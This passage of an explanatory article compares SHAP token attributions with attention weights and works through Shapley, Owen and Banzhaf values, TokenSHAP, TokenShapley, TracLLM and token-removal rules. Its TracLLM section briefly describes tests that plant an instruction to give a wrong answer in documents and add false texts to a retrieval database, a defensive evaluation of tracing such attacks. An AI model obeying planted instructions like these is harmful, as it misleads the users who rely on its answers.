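# Are SHAP token attributions reliable explanations of large language models, and how do they compare with attention weights?

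## What are token attributions and attention weights?

A token attribution is a score meant to measure how much one token, a small piece of a language model's input, contributed to a particular output. People compute these scores to find out which words led the model to produce an output, especially an odd one.

Token attributions and attention weights are two common kinds of scores used to explain how a language model's output relates to the words in its prompt. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, computes as it runs, and anyone with access to the network can read them. Both kinds of scores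 are usually shown as a heat map of the prompt, with darker colour behind the words that scored higher.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives typical list sizes of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, enough for most English words to have their own token. Rarer words are split into pieces, and words in other languages are split more. In the textbook's example, a line from a recipe takes 18 tokens in English and 33 in Spanish, where *hondo* ("deep") splits into *h* and *ondo*. A method that scores tokens will give *h* its own score, which may be hard to interpret.

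The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's immediate output is therefore a set of probabilities, which an attribution method can explain. In a later draft of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how to get a sentiment rating from these probabilities by giving the model a sentence, followed by a prompt for its sentiment, and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The difference between the two is a single number, which may change when a word is removed from the sentence.

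Longer answers must first be converted into a number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures how similar the answer to a shortened prompt is to the answer to the full prompt. Another option is to use the log-probability that the model gives its original answer when part of the prompt is removed.

### The Shapley value

Treat the *n* tokens of a prompt as players in a game, and call the whole set *N*. A coalition *S* is any subset of tokens that stays in the prompt while the rest are absent. The value function *v* gives each coalition a number, such as the sentiment score that the model produces from those tokens alone. (What "absent" means for a piece of text is a decision of its own. One can delete the token, mask it or put another in its place.)

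Now let the tokens join one at a time, in some order, and note how much the value changes when token *i* arrives. This change is the token's marginal contribution. It depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of *i* to the coalition *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all token orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The tokens before *i* can be arranged in |*S*|! ways and those after it in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways, out of *n*! orders in total.

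Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule in the early 1950s, proved that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole effect, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if two tokens make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither, they get the same score.
- Null player: a token that changes nothing in any coalition gets zero.
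- Linearity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each token's score is the sum of its two scores.

Efficiency means that the base value *v*(∅) plus the SHAP scores equals the model's actual output, so people can read the scores as shares of the difference between the output and the base value. Shapley set the value of the empty coalition to zero because a coalition with no players earns nothing. Naudot and colleagues drop that assumption for language models because an empty prompt is still a valid input and the model will produce something from it. Linearity lets users compute the scores for "probability of positive minus probability of negative" by subtracting the scores for the second probability from the scores for the first.

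The four axioms specify how to divide *v*, but not whether *v* is a good thing to divide. A different value function or a different way of removing tokens gives different scores that also satisfy the axioms. A prompt of 20 tokens has more than a million coalitions, so most programs evaluate only a sample of them.

### "Not good", worked through

A hypothetical sentiment model scores the two-token text "not good". It gives 0 for no tokens, −0.2 for "not" alone, 0.8 for "good" alone and −0.6 for "not good". The two tokens can be added in either order.

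| | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" joins first | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "good" joins first | −1.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Leave-one-out score | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

In the first order, "not" takes the score from 0 to −0.2, and "good" then takes it to −0.6, a contribution of −0.4. In the second order, "good" raises the score from 0 to 0.8, and "not" then lowers it to −0.6, a contribution of −1.4. The average contributions are −0.8 for "not" and +0.2 for "good", which add up to −0.6, as efficiency requires.

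The last row of the table gives a simpler measure, the leave-one-out score, which is the output with all tokens minus the output without token $i$, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. This is the token's contribution when it joins last, with no averaging. Without "not" the output would be 0.8, so "not" gets −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4. Without "good" it would be −0.2, so "good" gets −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4.

So the two methods give "good" opposite signs, and both are correct because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how "good" changes the score when "not" is present, and there it lowers the score. The Shapley value averages that decrease with the large increase "good" produces alone, and the result is slightly positive. The separate effects of the two words, 0.8 for "good" and −0.2 for "not", sum to 0.6, but the model gives the pair −0.6. The difference of −1.2 is an interaction, an effect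 that appears only when both words are present. The Shapley value assigns half of it to each word, which gives 0.2 for "good" and −0.8 for "not".

Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to the real effect. Here they total −1.8, three times that effect. Naudot and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two features are worth nothing separately and 1 together. Removing either one reduces the value to 0, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 1 and the total is 2. The total can also be too low. If either of two tokens is enough to produce the output, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the output depends on having at least one of them. The Shapley value gives each feature or token ½ in both examples. The advantages of leave-one-out are that it needs only *n* + 1 runs of the model and that its scores have a plain meaning.

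*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to FinBERT, a language model for financial text whose sentiment score runs from −1 to 1. The model gave a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter a score of about 0.94. A neutral sentence about a financial statement, used in place of an empty text, scored −0.04. The word "strong" received an attribution of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. These add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores. The attributions are therefore relative to the chosen neutral sentence. For example, the 0.05 for "earnings" measures how much that word adds to the score compared with "financial statement".

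### Attention weights

A transformer processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector (a long list of numbers), which the layer updates partly by mixing in information from other positions. Attention heads do this mixing. Each head computes three shorter vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value (unrelated to the value function above). The better the key at position *j* matches the query at position *i*, the more of *j*'s value the head mixes into the vector at *i*.

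Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, measured the match by the dot product of query and key and turned the results into shares with a function called softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors, *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each, and α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention weight, the share of position *i*'s total weight that goes to position *j*. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions that *i* can draw on. In a model that writes from left to right, these are *i* itself and everything before it. If three positions have scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

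Because of the softmax, the weights are never negative and always sum to 1. An attention weight therefore cannot show that "not" lowered a score, only that some position drew heavily on "not". Because the sum is fixed, one token's weight can rise only if another's falls.

A token also has no single attention weight. The encoder of the original transformer, the half that reads the input, had six layers with eight heads each, which gives 48 weights for every pair of positions. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on transformers (2025) gives 12 to 96 or more layers for language models, and every head has its own learned queries, keys and values. Getting one attention score per token requires choosing a layer, a head and the position that attends to the token, or a way to average over them. In a model that writes text, the last position is a natural choice because the model predicts the next token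 from there, but no layer or head is an equally obvious choice.

Even a well-chosen attention weight describes only one step of a long computation. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) points out that attention weights do not directly determine the model's output. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, and after the first layer the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from neighbouring tokens. Shapley scores are computed from the model's outputs over many runs and require no access to its internals, whereas attention weights require only one run but full access.

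### Faithful, plausible, stable, sensitive

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two ways to judge an explanation that the literature often conflates. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, which for token scores means that the high-scoring tokens are the ones the output depends on. They list Lundberg and Lee among the papers that conflate the two. Part of the original case for SHAP was that its scores agreed better with human intuition in user studies, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

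Most readers would prefer the Shapley map of "not good", which shows "not" in the negative colour and "good" in the positive one, because it matches how they think about the words. This preference reflects their own habits, since both the Shapley and leave-one-out maps are based on the same four numbers from the same model.

An attribution method needs both stability and sensitivity. Stability means that its scores stay nearly the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the random seed of the program that computes them or a rewording that doesn't affect the model's output. Sensitivity means that the scores change when the input or the model changes in a way that alters the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining (2026)* cites a 2018 finding on sensitivity by Adebayo and colleagues, that a method explains nothing about a model if it produces the same result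 after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers.

A program could make a heat map of a film review by colouring every word that appears in a list of emotional words. Its heat maps would look convincing and be perfectly stable, but they would be the same for every model because the program doesn't use the model at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more troubling example, a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Although its scores are random, this program would help people spot the model's errors and so would do well in a user study.

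Real heat maps can mislead in a similar way. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested a small sentiment model with a single attention layer (an older design than the transformer) on a scathing film review. The attention map highlighted "waste", as a reader would expect. They then constructed a second set of weights that favoured other words, including "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both sets.

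A heat map records the result for one input and one model, so it cannot show whether an explanation is stable, sensitive or faithful. Measuring stability and sensitivity requires comparing several runs, and testing faithfulness requires changing the model or its input and observing the output. Asking people to judge faithfulness by eye does not help either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

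They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so someone can nearly always find an input on which it fails. The useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the top-scored tokens and measuring how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, a thesis on the subject, warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across models and tasks.

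## How are Shapley values computed for tokens?

"Not good" has two tokens, four coalitions and one obvious number to explain. For a longer prompt with a written answer, we have to choose which pieces of text are the players, which number the value function returns, and which coalitions to run. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis.

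### Tokens, words or longer spans

The obvious players are the model's own tokens. The Mindful Modeler article *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens because "Krusty" splits into "Kr" and "usty" and "Krab" into "Kr" and "ab". A score for "usty" is of little use to a reader. A program can instead treat the pieces of a word as one player and keep or remove them together. The example then has six players, and the number of coalitions falls from 256 to 64. The tokens in a name, sentence or whole paragraph can be grouped in the same way.

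Merging players also changes the scores of the others. Suppose a filter for customer emails outputs 1 if the text contains "refund" and at least one of "late" and "broken", and 0 otherwise. The three words can join in six orders. "Refund" completes the condition in four of them, and "late" and "broken" in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If we treat "late" and "broken" as a single player, the filter outputs 1 only when both remaining players are present, so each gets 1/2. The score of "refund" drops from 2/3 to 1/2 although the filter is the same, so scores from word-level and phrase-level analyses are not directly comparable.

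### Which number to explain

For a single next token, the value function can return its probability, its log-probability, its logit (the raw score that the model feeds into the softmax) or its log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This choice affects the attributions. Suppose one word raises the probability of "yes" from 0.001 to 0.01 and the next word raises it to 0.1. The second word contributed ten times as much as the first in probability, but the same amount in log-probability.

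For a longer answer, a program can compute the log-probability of the original answer by teacher forcing. After each shortened prompt, it feeds the model that answer one token at a time, regardless of what the model would have written, and adds up the tokens' log-probabilities. Because Shapley values are linear, a prompt token's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens. With the eight-token question above and a six-token answer, there are 48 of these individual scores, as Mindful Modeler points out. Explaining where one particular word came from requires only the scores for that word. For instance, SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* explains the single token "vodka" in the fixed output "They love their vodka!" to see which nationality in the prompt makes it likely.

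Some commercial models return text but no log-probabilities. A program can then set the value to 1 if the most likely token stays the same and 0 if it changes, but this misses any change too small to alter that token. The alternative is to compare the original answer with the new one, which the SHAP library does by using a second model to estimate how likely the original is, given the new one.

The two approaches can give different results. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* uses both to explain a small model's summary of a news article about Welsh rugby. The summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies says". With the model's own log odds, the top passage for the word "New" is "succeeding deposed David Pickering following governing body elections", at 1.06, which is a sensible reason to write "New". With the text comparison, the top passage for the same word is about players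 who had moved to or from French clubs, at 0.33. That passage scored about 0.01 with the log odds.

### Sampling the orders

At ten model runs per second, evaluating all 2²⁰ coalitions of a 20-token prompt takes 29 hours, and a 30-token prompt takes more than three years. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features.

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value most closely. It averages each token's marginal contributions over a random sample of token orders instead of all of them. For each order, the program starts with an empty prompt, adds the tokens one at a time, putting each in its original position in the text, and runs the model after every addition.

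One order for 20 tokens requires 19 new runs, since all orders share the empty and the full prompt. A hundred orders take 1,902 runs. The average has no systematic error, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Efficiency holds exactly even with a single order, because the steps from the empty prompt to the full one always add up to the whole effect. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

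### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, computes the same values by regression. It approximates the value function with a simple additive one, in which each token that is present adds a fixed amount:

$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

It then picks the amounts that minimise the weighted squared error $\sum_S \pi(S)\,[v(S) - u(S)]^2$, where the weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

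$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so *u* must match *v* exactly on both, which gives efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted amounts are the Shapley values.

The fit for "not good" can be checked by hand. The two exact matches require $\phi_0 = 0$ and scores that sum to −0.6. The words' separate values, −0.2 for "not" and 0.8 for "good", sum to 0.6, so the scores must total 1.2 less than these values. Both single-word coalitions have the same weight, so squared error is smallest when each score is 0.6 below the word's separate value. That gives −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good", as before.

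With 20 tokens, a coalition of one token has a weight of 0.05, and a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. This is partly because there are 184,756 coalitions of ten, but their combined weight is also only 0.19, compared with 1 for the 20 single-token coalitions. The regression therefore gives the most weight to prompts that are nearly empty or nearly complete, where the effect of one token is easiest to isolate.

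The weights make the result a Shapley value. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of additive function but uses weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee show that its scores generally differ from the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that different weights lead to different known ways of dividing a game's value.

For a long prompt, the program fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, so the scores are estimates. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), the main advantage of this method over estimating each token's score separately is that every run of the model helps estimate all the scores.

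### The partition method and Owen values

Most users who explain a text with the SHAP library get the partition method rather than KernelSHAP. The partition method is the default for text, according to *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024), a thesis that documents the code. The method arranges the tokens in a binary tree, grouping neighbouring tokens into small groups and those into larger ones. It then considers only the orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. Averaging a token's marginal contributions over those orders gives its Owen value.

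In the email example, put "late" and "broken" in one group. Two of the six orders have "refund" arriving between them, and the Owen value leaves those out. In the remaining four, "refund" completes the condition twice and the other words once each, so the values are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. "Refund" gets what it would get if the group were a single player, and the group then divides its half. (Strictly, the Owen value has one level of groups. Fulop notes that with groups inside groups the result is a Winter value, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses that name as well.)

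The program works from the top of the tree down. It first runs the model on the left half of the text and on the right half, and divides the whole effect between them as in the two-word example. It then splits the left half into its two parts and runs each twice, once with the right half of the text absent and once with it present. It does the same for the right half, and so on down to single tokens. For four tokens this takes 12 runs instead of 16, because the method skips the four coalitions that contain one token from each pair. A balanced tree over 16 tokens needs 172 runs, while exact Shapley values need 65,536. According to the SHAP documentation, the running time is quadratic in the number of tokens.

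Even that takes too many runs for a long article, so the program stops splitting when it reaches its run limit and divides a group's score evenly among its tokens. In the rugby example, the 11 tokens in the passage about the elections share a score of 1.06. A heat map colours them all alike, and readers could easily conclude that they matter equally, but the program never tested whether "elections" mattered more than "following".

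### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, designed a method for chat models that needs only the text of the answers. It works as follows.

1. Split the prompt into *n* tokens or longer pieces, and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make *n* shortened prompts, each lacking exactly one token.
3. Add a random sample of other token subsets. A sampling ratio sets how many.
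4. Run the model on every shortened prompt.
5. Compare each answer with the original by the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors, which list the words in a text and give rarer words more weight.
6. For each token, take the average similarity over the prompts that contain it, minus the average over the prompts that do not.
7. Normalise the scores.

The comparison in step 5 depends on shared words. An answer that reverses the original's meaning by adding "not" will score close to 1, while a good paraphrase may score far lower. The sampling ratio in step 3 is a fraction of all 2ⁿ subsets, so the number of runs still doubles with each added token. A ratio of 0.01 means about 10,000 runs for 20 tokens and more than 10 million for 30.

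Step 6 is a bigger problem, because it doesn't compute a Shapley value. The text of Horovicz and Goldshmidt's preprint describes a correct Shapley estimator, which draws a coalition size at random, draws a coalition of that size, measures the token's marginal contribution and averages over many draws. But the algorithm printed alongside it takes the difference of averages instead, and so does the published version.

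To see what that difference measures, pair every coalition that lacks token *i* with the same coalition plus *i*. Over all coalitions, the average with *i* minus the average without it is the plain average of the marginal contributions:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. It gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The two values differ because most coalitions are medium-sized. Of all subsets of 20 tokens, 96% contain between 6 and 14 tokens. Fitting KernelSHAP's additive function with equal weights on all coalitions, including the empty and full ones, also gives the Banzhaf value. TokenSHAP's random sample approximates the Banzhaf value, though the prompts in step 2, which it always includes,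 distort the result somewhat.

The email filter gives different scores under each rule:

| Rule | "refund" | "late" | "broken" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Owen, "late" and "broken" grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value is a reasonable measure of a token's average effect, but it lacks efficiency. Normalising the values makes them sum to 1 again but doesn't recover the Shapley values. The normalised value of "refund" is three times that of "late", while its Shapley value is four times as large.

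Horovicz and Goldshmidt checked their estimates against what they call the true Shapley values by computing the cosine similarity between the two. This check is too coarse to reveal the problem, since the Shapley and Banzhaf scores in the email example have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

The published algorithm also seems to contain a misprint. It sets the number of prompts to the smaller of *n* and the sampling budget, but the larger must be intended. As written, the algorithm never draws a random subset and uses only the *n* prompts that each omit one token. It therefore ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does, and it gives "late" and "broken" negative scores although neither ever lowers the filter's output.

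To evaluate TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. A good method should give these words lower scores than the original ones. The difference in mean importance between original and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings from the model Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores.

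TokenSHAP did best, but random scores also produced a gap of 0.017 between original and inserted words, half the size of TokenSHAP's. That gap should be close to zero, because random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted. It suggests either a good deal of noise or some effect of the normalisation, and the paper gives no margin of error. The test also assumes that inserted words don't affect the model's answer. If one does, a faithful method should give it a high score, but the test would count that as a mistake. The test didn't include leave-one-out or KernelSHAP, so the result cannot show that averaging over coalitions helped. At most, it is weak evidence that TokenSHAP's scores partly reflect which words are irrelevant.

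### TokenShapley's nearest-neighbour game

Despite the similar name, *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a different method. It is designed to find the words in a supplied document that support a particular word in an answer, such as a year or a name. It computes exact Shapley values efficiently by changing the underlying cooperative game.

The program builds a datastore with one entry for each token in the document. Each entry pairs the token with a hidden state, a vector that a model computes from the text before that token. To explain a token in the answer, the program computes the same kind of vector from the question and the answer so far, then finds the entries with the most similar vectors. The entries are the players, and a coalition of them is worth 1 if its nearest entries predict the answer token by weighted vote, and 0 if they don't. Xiao and colleagues used only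 the nearest entry in their experiments.

Suppose the answer token is "1969", the nearest entry in the datastore holds "1972" and the second nearest holds "1969". The second entry alone has value 1, but any coalition that includes the first has value 0 because the first wins the vote. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for the entry with "1969" and −1/2 for the one with "1972". Known formulas give the Shapley values for such games without listing the coalitions, in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the document's length.

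The program never runs the language model on a shortened document. Its scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour vote, which may not behave like the model. In that vote, only a token identical to the answer token can get a positive score. If a document reports that a trial was "not successful" and the model correctly answers "No", then "not" cannot get a positive score. If "No" appears nowhere in the document, every score is zero, however much the answer depends on the document.

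TokenShapley works well for finding sources. On QuoteSum, where annotators had marked which passage each short answer came from, it picked the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3, against 83.9% for a method that compares hidden states directly. A second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it depends on the model's own behaviour. Xiao and colleagues removed the top-scored sentences from news articles and measured how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. With Llama 3, the drop was 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits a regression to 64 runs of the model on random subsets of sentences. Xiao and colleagues rightly note that ContextCite directly optimises this measure.

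*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) alters the scores further by setting TokenShapley's negative scores to zero before summing them by segment, so they no longer satisfy efficiency.

*MaxShapley* (2025) changes the game in another way, for search engines that write an answer from several web sources. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. MaxShapley then calculates the value of every coalition of sources from those ratings, without running the model again. On one set of questions that require several sources, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens to identify the relevant sources about as well. The scores reflect the rating model's judgment of how well each source supports the answer, not whether the source caused it.

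### Searching long contexts with TracLLM

A prompt with several documents can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and even permutation sampling then takes a lot of compute because most runs process a long input. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) still runs the model but searches only for the *K* passages that contributed most to an output, rather than scoring every passage.

With 200 passages and *K* = 5, the program starts with eight groups of 25. It estimates a Shapley value for each group and keeps the best five. It then splits each remaining group in half, scores the ten halves and keeps the best five, repeating this until each group is a single passage. This takes at most six rounds and 58 runs per sampled order, compared with about 200 runs when every passage is a player. The prompts also get shorter as groups drop out. However, if a group contains one passage that makes the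 output more likely and another that makes it less likely, their effects can cancel, causing the program to discard both.

Wang and colleagues also deliberately depart from the Shapley value. They average only the largest marginal contributions, for example the top 20%, because a passage that matters only in combination with another contributes nothing in many orders. For the email filter, this gives "refund" a score of 1 and the other two words about 0.83 each. Averaging this way makes contributing words easier to find, but the scores no longer sum to the effect, and the fourfold difference between "refund" and "late" almost disappears. TracLLM can also combine several attribution methods by taking each passage's highest score.

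The method was tested on planted text, so the correct attribution was known. In one test, an instruction to give a specific wrong answer was inserted at five random places in a long document from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. In another, five false texts were added to the database from which a system retrieves passages to answer questions from NQ, a collection of search queries. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the reported passages that had been planted.

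| Method | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: seconds | NQ: precision | NQ: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out fails because, with five planted copies, removing one changes almost nothing. Permutation sampling used only five orders per document in the first test and ten in the second, which kept its running time close to TracLLM's, so its results reflect the small number of orders more than a fault in the Shapley value.

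The first row weakens the case for elaborate methods. Running the model on each passage alone and measuring how likely the output becomes did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue, in about a hundredth of the time, and nearly as well on NQ. This approach suits these attacks because a single planted passage is usually enough to produce the wrong answer. It provides much less evidence when the output depends on two passages together. For example, if one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie, so a method has to test them together to find them.

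## How should a token be removed?

TracLLM removes whole passages, which usually leaves text that someone could have written, but removing single tokens mostly leaves fragments. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which deletion can reduce to "movie bad". A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output when tokens are added in random order. On average, half of the other tokens are still missing when it is added, so the value depends heavily on the model's output for fragments.

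Such inputs are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the texts the model was trained on. The model still returns a number, but that number may reflect the damage to the text as well as the missing words. For instance, a chat model may reply that the message looks incomplete, which produces a large change in the value function that has little to do with the removed word. A fragment can also state something false. As *TabSHAP* (2026) points out, deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0". TabSHAP therefore removes the whole field at once and keeps the surrounding instructions.

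### Six removal rules

A program can remove "waste" from the phrase "an utter waste of time" in at least six ways, and each measures the word's effect relative to a different baseline.

| Removal rule | What the model receives | "Waste" is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "an utter of time" | a shorter, ungrammatical text |
| Mask or padding token | "an utter (mask) of time" | a marker for missing text |
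| Zero embedding | a vector of zeros in place of the word's vector | an input that matches no token |
| Blocked attention | the full phrase, but no other position can draw on "waste" | a gap of the same length |
| Random replacement | "an utter Tuesday of time" | an arbitrary word |
| Language-model fill-in | "an utter lack of time" | a word that fits the context |

Deletion works with any model, including commercial ones that only accept text, but it shifts all later tokens to earlier positions. Blocking attention keeps them in place but requires access to the network. It also requires choosing which attention links to block. If only the link from "waste" to the position that predicts the answer is cut, the vectors at neighbouring positions can still pass on information about the word.

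These two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured the information about a third text that a model gains from two others only when it has both. Over 325 sets of texts, this quantity averaged +0.32 bits per token when the missing texts were left out and −0.09 when attention to them was blocked. The sign differed in 59% of cases. Like a Shapley value, the quantity comes from comparing a model's outputs with and without part of its input. The paper favors omission for this task and blocked attention for conversations with several turns, where omitting one speaker's words would alter the model's internal vectors for every later message.

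Mask tokens suit BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in masked words. Most models that write text have no mask token, so the program has to choose a substitute, which may not have a neutral effect on the model's output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens with large language models on the grounds that they cancel a word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artifacts. This strong assumption needs to be checked for each model.

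Instead of deleting a token, a program can sometimes replace it with words saying that the information is missing. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions as people with given attributes, then removed the three attributes with the highest Shapley values. Deleting them changed 52.9% of the answers, and replacing them with "not recorded" changed 54.3%. These totals are similar, but the two methods may not have changed the same answers. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the answer about 29.5% of the time, so much of the apparent effect of either method may be noise.

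Replacing tokens with zero embeddings can work well in one setting and badly in another. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained a small network to recognise correctly nested brackets until it made no mistakes, so its output had to depend on which brackets matched. They then checked how highly a Shapley-based score for pairs of tokens ranked the matching pairs, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. Zero embeddings gave 0.56, while swapping each bracket for one of the other type gave 1.00. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they checked grammatically linked words instead, and zero embeddings did best of the four rules they tried, with 0.75 against 0.67 for padding tokens. The RoBERTa result is weaker evidence because nobody knows how far that model relies on those grammatical links.

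### Which rule disturbs the model least?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five rules for removing tokens. They trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa for each of two tasks, classifying film reviews by sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens under each rule and measured the models' accuracy.

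Blocked attention and mask tokens preserved accuracy best. On the film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.5 points more accuracy with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over fill-ins from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though fill-ins should give the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar to the model. Fill-ins may also lower accuracy because a fluent replacement can itself be evidence for the wrong label, such as "joy" after "an utter" in a negative review.

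Whether unfamiliar inputs are a problem depends on what an explanation is meant to show. If a model's confidence drops when a mask token replaces a word, the replacement did cause the drop, as Hase and colleagues accept. But they argue that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. A program explains a rating by comparing the model's output for the word with its output for a mask token, which never occurred in that training. The second output depends largely on chance factors such as the random numbers the training started from, so two versions of the model could rate every word the same and still get different explanations.

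Their solution is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with at least half of its tokens removed and its original label kept. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the rules, but lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points. The method only works for people who train their own classifier, because for anyone else the explanation would describe a different model from the one they are using.

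### Interventional and conditional values

When a program replaces tokens rather than deleting them, it can average over many possible replacements. Let *f* be the number to explain, $x_S$ the tokens it keeps and $x'_{\bar S}$ the replacements for the rest. The interventional value function draws the replacements from a collection of background texts *D*, regardless of the tokens that remain:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

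The conditional value function draws only replacements that fit those tokens:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_{\bar S} \sim p(\cdot \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

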